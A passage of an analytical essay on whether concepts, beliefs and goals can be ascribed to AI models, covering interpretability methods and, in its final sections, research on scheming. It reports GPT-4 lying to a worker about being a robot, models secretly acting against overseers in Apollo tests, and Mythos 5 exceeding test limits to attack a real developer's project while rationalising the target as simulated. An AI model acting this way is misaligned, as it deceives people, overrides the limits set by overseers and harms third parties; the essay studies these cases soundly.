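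The passages that most activated one feature in a randomised network mentioned the town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. The feature evidently responded to the letters "Stark", but a language model labelled it "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The label turned a repeated piece of spelling into an abstract human idea, much as Heider and Simmel's audience saw triangles chasing each other.

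A random network can pass such tests because the text already has structure. If a word goes in as the same numbers each time, it comes out as the same numbers each time, even if the steps in between are random. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that features in trained models are meaningless. In the later layers of these models, features responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect if they concerned something more abstract. The standard scores did not capture this difference from the random networks, where features stayed tied to one word or a few.

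Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each direction in the dictionary started out random and could turn by no more than about 37 degrees during training. Labels for its features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. On a test of whether researchers could use features to change one fact in a model without disturbing others, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. So even success in changing what a model does may not show that researchers have found the model's own features.

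They also made artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. In the more realistic version of this test, four kinds of autoencoder rebuilt about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders mainly found the directions that were active most often.

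A good labelling score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has the concept in the label. The evidence is stronger if the feature also reappears in other autoencoders, is missing from a random network, and changes the model's behaviour as we would expect from the label. The code for "mine" in the Othello model does well on the comparable tests for probes. Few automatically labelled features have undergone all three tests.

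### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should invent new words instead of relying on old ones, because they assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single unit in a network, now known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether a piece of writing was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment*ₘ*", with an *m* for "machine", to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. Heyes recommended clumsy terms when describing animals for much the same reason.

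They also propose a way to give such words a meaning. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it, until prompts containing the word produce the responses they want. In one experiment, a version of Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word, "good*ₘ*", on the contrast between its favourites and its least favourites. When they asked for an answer that was "extremely not good*ₘ*", the model tended to refuse to answer, a kind of response it often rated lowest. Because the model gave nearly everything a 4 out of 5, its ratings of the two kinds of answer differed only modestly, with 3.8 for "extremely good*ₘ*" and 3.2 for "extremely not good*ₘ*".

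Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words even if a long enough description could explain any new concept, because such a description would be too cumbersome to use in conversation. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later tested both words and descriptions in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven kinds of response, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, then asked the model to explain each word and replaced the word in the prompt with the explanation. On average, the new words moved the model's responses 92 per cent of the way to the target, compared with 83 per cent for the model's long explanations and 39 per cent for the best one-word synonyms it offered.

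This resembles Dennett's distinction between describing a thought and expressing it. The long description mostly worked, although no single English word would have. But people had chosen all seven concepts, so the experiment does not show that models have concepts of their own that English lacks.

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that meant "in a single sentence", its suggestions included "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its responses from 43 sentences to 16. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models therefore respond to "lack" as a request for brevity, which English speakers wouldn't expect. If models can share word uses that are unfamiliar to readers, one model might write a label that helps another predict a feature but misleads people.

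### Teaching grandmasters

The best evidence that a machine can have concepts people lack comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a direction only if it helped another program choose the same moves as AlphaZero, and if activations from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than those from human games. For each remaining direction, they collected chess positions in which it mattered.

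Four leading grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of these positions. They then studied its solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage:

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player's gain was only one puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may partly have learned AlphaZero's general style. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. But the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so they may have learned more than their scores show.

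The players learned from examples, without being given a new word or definition. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where it would provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn near the king. In some lines, the weakness this created would later justify giving up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster had wanted to put the bishop directly on the square it would retreat to anyway, and afterwards called AlphaZero's move "clever". Chess players already have words for provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but AlphaZero was unusual in how it combined them and when it favored the combination. This supports Hewitt and colleagues' premise that machines can have unfamiliar concepts, but gives less support to the claim that we need new words to understand them.

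### Will human and machine concepts converge?

Some researchers expect the problem to shrink as models improve, partly because language models learn from human text. People choose their words using human concepts, so a model that didn't track the difference between cats and dogs would often predict the wrong word. This is a reason to expect English words to fit a language model's features, but it doesn't apply to a dog's thoughts, because dogs don't learn from text.

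This argument shows only that a model's concepts must be good enough to predict text. A feature for words that start with L can miss "lion" and still be good enough, as long as another feature detects "lion". Some models treat "lack" as a request for brevity even though they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Hewitt and colleagues add that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's response in ways that people can't yet explain.

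The other reason is that people and machines have to deal with the same world. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in AlphaZero's activity. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so the shared concepts presumably come from chess itself. But the researchers were looking for human concepts, so their method was likely to find the overlap and miss any concepts that people don't have, which Schut and colleagues later looked for.

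In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states it, networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, which suggests they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical. Drawing on *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, it suggests some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become easier to find as networks grow.

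*The Concept of Representation in ML* also argues that agreement between networks would not settle what they represent, because the disjunction problem would remain. Two frogs from the same pond have almost identical nervous systems, but this similarity can't show whether they represent flies or small dark moving things. Two networks could likewise agree about which pictures resemble each other, yet both lack the exact boundary that people draw around "dog".

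Othello-GPT shows how a shared world can lead a network to a concept other than the one people expect. It recovered the board without being told that one existed, as the argument from a shared world predicts. But it distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, as the rules required, rather than black discs from white. Researchers could describe this distinction with the ordinary English words "mine" and "yours", but the difficulty was in thinking to try them.

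## Can a particular belief or goal be ascribed to an AI model?

If researchers had correctly named every feature in a language model, they could list the concepts active in it at any moment and still not know what it believed or wanted. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition would not be enough, because a system can represent a war as something that has broken out or as something to bring about. To know what the system is likely to do, we need to know its propositional attitudes, such as whether it believes a proposition or wants to make it true.

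### A log of thoughts

Chalmers's proposed goal for research is "thought logging". A second system would take in the facts about a model's computations, and perhaps about its surroundings, and print a running list of the model's attitudes. For a chess program, part of the log might read:

Goal: to checkmate the opponent.

Judgement (90 per cent confident): giving up the rook forces checkmate.

Goal: to give up the rook.

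Action: rook takes pawn.

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Nobody will ever know that much about a person's brain, but researchers know nearly everything about an AI model's computations.

A complete log of a model's attitudes would be impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. A model's standing beliefs of this kind would be in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its current judgements would be in its activations.

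Each line of the log also has to be a sentence, which raises the problem of the dog's dish again. "To give up the rook" and "to give up the piece in the corner" would describe the same move, and there might be no difference between them in the program's state. Chalmers accepts that our language may be unable to express some contents, and that these may need a new notation.

### What current methods leave out

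Researchers have several methods that could contribute to such a log, and Chalmers finds that each lacks something different.

Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model stores a fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. They could make the model answer "Rome" by editing it at that point, and it then also advised flying to Rome to see the tower. But when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, the edited model did not mention the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions. Causal tracing also deals with only one fact at a time, and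 it covers beliefs but not goals.

A probe can test for a whole proposition, such as that the key is in the chest, but it needs examples with known answers, and nobody has these for a model's goals. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues made the method more flexible by training one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country. Together the probes could recover "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations for a passage that also put other people in other countries, which is a small step towards telling who is doing what to whom.

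Sparse autoencoders can find concepts without labelled data, but they don't show how those concepts combine or what attitude the model has toward the combination. It also isn't always clear that a feature is a concept. One feature in an Anthropic model was active when the model flattered people. It might be the concept of flattery or only part of what makes the model flatter, and a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

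Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can leave out things that influenced the answer, even though it often labels its own goals and guesses and looks like a record of the model's thinking. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern, much like the shoppers who picked the stockings on the right.

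### Attitudes for mice and thermostats

Some people think that AI models have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind or contents structured like sentences. A mouse with an inner map of its surroundings has such an attitude, because the map can be right or wrong. So does a thermostat that represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70.

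If a model stores the layout of a city as something like a map, this category lets us log the map without claiming that the model holds thousands of separate beliefs about streets. Chalmers suggests giving such contents as sets of possible worlds, which here means all the ways things could be that would make the map correct. But this method loses some distinctions. A triangle is equilateral in exactly the possible worlds where it is equiangular, so we could not tell from such a log which of the two a model was representing.

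The category is also so broad that it includes thermostats, so saying that a chat model has a goal in this sense tells us little about how it will behave. A thermostat has one way to pursue its goal, while the interesting claims about AI models are that they pursue goals in many ways and try another when one is blocked. Bennett's unity condition distinguishes these cases, but Chalmers's definition alone does not.

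To decide which attitude a system has, Chalmers looks at the information a state carries and how the system uses that state. Both ideas also shaped the dispute about the frog. According to the second, a system wants something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers thinks information works best for perception and use works best for abstract concepts, and that neither is likely to be enough alone. Even combined, they can leave several possible answers, as they did for the frog.

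### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a more demanding test for large language models (LLMs). They begin with how people find out what others believe. If someone chooses between getting a dollar if it rains and getting a dollar if it snows, we can tell which they think is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar and might not care about it. Models also share no evolutionary history with us, so we lack much of what we rely on when we interpret a dog.

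Herrmann and Levinstein therefore take advantage of researchers' access to a model's activations. They look there for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and they ask how far the state meets four standards:

- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and survive rewording. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
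- **Uniformity.** The same state should work for different subjects, such as arithmetic and geography.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough on its own. For example, a state that marked sentences as "believed by most Westerners" would be accurate on any list of uncontroversial facts, and it might be nearly as coherent as a state that tracked truth.

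The standard of accuracy follows Davidson's principle that we can interpret a creature only if we assume that most of its beliefs are true. Coherence also requires the state to cover sentences built from other sentences with words like "and" and "not". This requirement is close to the generality constraint, so if Beck is right about how animals think, their states would fail the test however well they guided behaviour. The four standards are therefore a test for beliefs of roughly the human kind, and a model that fails it might still have attitudes in Chalmers's wider sense.

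Some critics argue that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and we came to track the truth about many things because this helped us reproduce.

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that models did not plan far ahead and showed hardly any behaviour apart from producing text. Models now work for hours on tasks of their own, trying one approach after another, so there is much more behaviour to study.

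### Truth and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations, and the probes did well. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had therefore not found a general mark of truth.

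In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation. In the models they studied, truth affected activations along two directions. One responded to truth in the same way for all sentences, while the other reversed for negated ones. A simplified example, in which both effects are the same size, shows what happens to a probe that learns from sentences without "not" and so adds the two together:

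| Sentence | Direction that tracks truth | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The probe separates the first two sentences perfectly but can't separate the last two. The direction that reverses is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, so "Paris and France go together" would describe it better than "true". By training on both kinds of sentence, Bürger and colleagues isolated the direction that tracked truth, and they distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy.

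The probes in Garg's study that carried over from numbers to translations are also evidence of some uniformity. The standard of use is harder to meet, because a probe can detect whether a statement is true from a state that the model does not use. Researchers can test for use by altering the state and checking whether the model then treats a falsehood as true, both when asked directly and in its advice and inferences.

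Even a probe that met all four standards would classify only sentences that people had chosen, whatever categories the model used to represent the subject.

### Sentences read out of activations

Newer methods let researchers ask about activations in ordinary English. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues described "activation oracles", which are language models that take another model's activations as part of their input. The researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they know, then ask it other kinds of questions. One test model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and an oracle could often name the word from the model's activations.

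An oracle will also answer questions that have no good answer. If we ask what the model is planning, the oracle will describe a plan in a grammatical sentence, whether or not the activations contain anything so definite. It may add structure that was not there, like a translator of "Nim banana".

Millicent Li and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that this is a practical problem. They examined several methods in which one language model describes another's activations, and found that the describing model could pass the usual tests without access to those activations. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected information in the describing model instead of information in the model being described.

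The secret word is better evidence because it was not in the text and the oracle could only have got it from the model's activations. It is also easy to check, since a word either is the secret word or isn't. An oracle's claim that a model "suspects" something is much harder to check. We could give the oracle activations from an unrelated conversation and see whether it produced the same claim. We could also offer it several rival sentences, as the experimenters offered the jays different trays, and see whether it consistently chose one. If it chose "suspects", "has noticed" and "is pretending" equally often, we could learn nothing about the model from the choice of verb.

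### Asking the model itself

A dog can't tell us what it thinks, and Beck doubted that it would help much if it could. Models can answer in fluent English, but they learned to talk about beliefs and desires from billions of sentences by people who have them. A model could therefore produce the sentence "I believe that the key is in the chest" in the right circumstances even if the sentence didn't depend on any such belief. Companies also train models to describe themselves in particular ways. When a person says sincerely that the cat is in the oak, we normally treat that as good evidence that they believe it. We have less reason to treat a model's statement this way until someone has shown that it depends on the state it describes.

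In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this dependence by putting a known state into a model. He found the pattern of activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unusual thought and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It hardly ever reported one when he had added nothing. So some of its reports did depend on its internal state.

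In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had written an odd word, such as "bread" in reply to a sentence about a painting. When he asked whether it had meant to, the model normally said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, it more often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason for choosing it. The model was evidently checking something about its earlier state, but its explanation for choosing "bread" was no more reliable than the shoppers' explanations for choosing their stockings.

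These results support using self-reports cautiously. A model may be able to say that something is present without accurately saying why, or in what form. For example, the report "There is something here about loudness" could be right even if "I was thinking about shouting" was wrong.

### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chat model as playing a character. The model has learned from text in which all sorts of people speak, and it continues a conversation as a suitable character would. We can then say that the character believes something or is lying, as we would about a character in a play, without saying the same of the model.

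They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, then asks questions about it and eventually gives up. The model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits them equally well. So the model need not have had any one object in mind, even though it said it was thinking of something.

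This is an unusually clear case of indeterminate content because researchers can rerun a model from the same point as often as they like, whereas nobody could rerun the life of Dennett's Ella to settle what she wanted. The result also depends on how the model works. Many current models can write private notes before they reply, and a note saying "a teapot" at the start would have given the model something definite to stay consistent with.

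Rerunning the model also helps to explain its false statements. If it gives a different wrong date each time, it is probably making the date up. If it gives the same wrong date however someone phrases the question, it has probably learned the wrong date. If it gives the wrong date only when it has instructions to sell something, "the character is lying" may be the most useful description.

It is harder to say what the model itself wants. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman address this using interpretationism, the view, versions of which Davidson and Dennett held, that a thing has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. A chat model might want to predict the next word, to be helpful, or to play whatever role the conversation calls for, and most of its ordinary replies are consistent with all three.

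We can look for cases where the candidate beliefs or goals predict different behavior, just as a picture of a penguin separates being a bird from flying. If an angry exchange makes an insult the most likely next remark and the model stays polite, then "it wants to continue the text in the most likely way" predicts badly, at least if "most likely" means most likely in ordinary human writing. "It wants to help" and "it wants approval" predict different responses when somebody shows the model a poor business plan and hopes for praise, which models have sometimes given. A single goal may not explain all of this behavior, and the best explanation may not involve a goal that people have.

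A model's actions have real effects even when it is role-playing. If it plays a character that deletes files, and it has access to somebody's files, it will delete them. Whether we ascribe the goal to the model or to the character, we need to know how persistently the model will pursue it and what would make it stop.

### Scheming and signing apes

People worry most about ascriptions of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. It argues that the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. It recommends that researchers studying scheming actively avoid these faults.

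In an anecdote from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 contacted a worker during safety testing to get a puzzle solved that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had poor eyesight. Many people repeated this as a case of an AI deciding to deceive someone, but researchers had prompted several of the steps, much as Nim's teachers had prompted his signs. A single exchange can't show what the model would have done without that prompting.

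Later tests have looked more like experiments. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, told several models to achieve a goal at all costs, and some secretly acted against their overseers. Without that instruction, the models did this less often, though some still did it occasionally. Comparing the two conditions helps show how much of the behaviour was due to the instruction. Most of the ape projects lacked this kind of control.

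The comparison with apes has limits. Terrace asked whether Nim's signs had any grammar, but nobody doubts that a language model's sentences do. With models, we risk accepting a well-formed sentence about a plan as proof that the model has that plan. Misreading a chimpanzee's signs was also mainly a scientific error, because the signs could do little harm.

Refusing to describe models in terms of beliefs and goals also has drawbacks. Chalmers grants that we could in principle predict everything a model does from its computations alone. But such an account would be very hard for people to follow, and it would not explain why the model acted as it did or show what different actions have in common. If a model finds one way past a restriction today and an unrelated way tomorrow, two separate technical descriptions give no reason to expect a third. De Waal, writing about apes, called this danger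 anthropodenial. The sensible course is to use words like "goal" as hypotheses and say what would count against them.

### Did the model take its target to be real?

An incident in July 2026 provides a test case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where several of the researchers who wrote *Lessons from a Chimp* worked, was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to compromise a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) says that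 no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the stranger as a "persona", as though the project's owner were a character in the exercise. Its reasoning gave mixed evidence about whether it believed it was attacking a simulation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model judged that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was "genuinely real", yet it went on to treat the people there as part of the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers were still unsure how far the model had believed the scenario to be fictional.

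Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran experiments for AISI that nobody could run on an animal. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of events with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the owner was a real person with no connection to the test. From each version, they let the model continue the task, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed, and separately asked it about the owner.

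After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the rules. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results bear on several things that we might say about the model:

| Possible report | What it should say when asked | What evidence that the target is real should do |
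|---|---|---|
| It believed that the target was simulated | That the target is simulated | Stop the attack, once the evidence persuades it |
| It believed that the target was real and attacked anyway | That the target is real, if it answers candidly | Make no difference |
| It had no settled belief about this | Different things at different moments | Change its answers, perhaps without changing its actions |

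Saying only that the model believed the target was simulated explains too little, because evidence that changed its answers did not change its conduct. Someone could reply that the answers and the conduct came from different runs. The copy that answered the question had just been asked to think about the owner, while the copy that continued the task had not, and might have convinced itself again that the target was simulated.

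There is some evidence that this happened. When Järviniemi and colleagues gave the model all 16 pieces of information and asked about the owner after every step, its answers increasingly described the owner as simulated, although it had received no information to support this. This also counts against the report that the model steadily believed the target was real, unless its later answers were insincere.

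The results also depended on the exact question. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models in this way, and six often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm a real person. When the models were asked only whether the owner was real, three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. A person must be real to be harmed as a real person, so a model with coherent beliefs should answer both questions the same way. These models fall short on coherence, and the state behind their answers falls short on use because it does not guide what they do in the task.

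The third report therefore fits best. As with the woman who keeps her clock fast, no single "that" clause accounts for both the model's statements and its actions. Chalmers similarly suggests that a model whose verdict depends on how someone asks may have beliefs only relative to a context. In many runs the matter may not have come up at all, since across the models tested only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

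Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning" as an explanation. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the owner was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the owner was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. In about a third, it argued that this target must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes what it was trying to show. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the owner was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

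"Motivated" is a human word, and Summerfield and colleagues would ask what it adds. There is good evidence that the model's errors all favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues think this bias probably comes from training that rewarded finished tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this. We don't need to suppose that the model wanted to deceive itself or was hiding its own view of the facts.

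Another weakness in the evidence is that the owner was real in July but everyone in the follow-up was simulated, so a model that said so there was correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it so readily thought it was in a simulation. In a larger set of 100 invented scenarios, it said in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Almost everything we know about what the models took to be real also comes from their own words, which Järviniemi and colleagues say they had no clear way to verify. A probe could help. Researchers might train one on real and fictional people in ordinary text, check that it worked on other subjects, and then follow its output through the task. If changing the internal state that the probe detects stopped the attack when changing the summary had not, we would have better grounds for saying whether the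 model took the owner to be real.

We can say more about Mythos 5's goal. In the larger set of scenarios, it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it held back, it mostly gave practical reasons, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 almost never went that far, and mostly explained that such an attack was harmful or against the rules. So even when neither model attacks, we can predict that Mythos 5 would be more likely than Opus 5 to attack if the practical obstacles were removed. The description "it was trying to complete the task by whatever route was open" covers Mythos 5's different attempts, and it applies whether or not the model thought the owner was real.

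It is also safe to report, de re, that the model tried to compromise the work of the project's owner, however the model conceived of its target. For the owner, and for anyone deciding whether to give such a model internet access, this report matters most. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.
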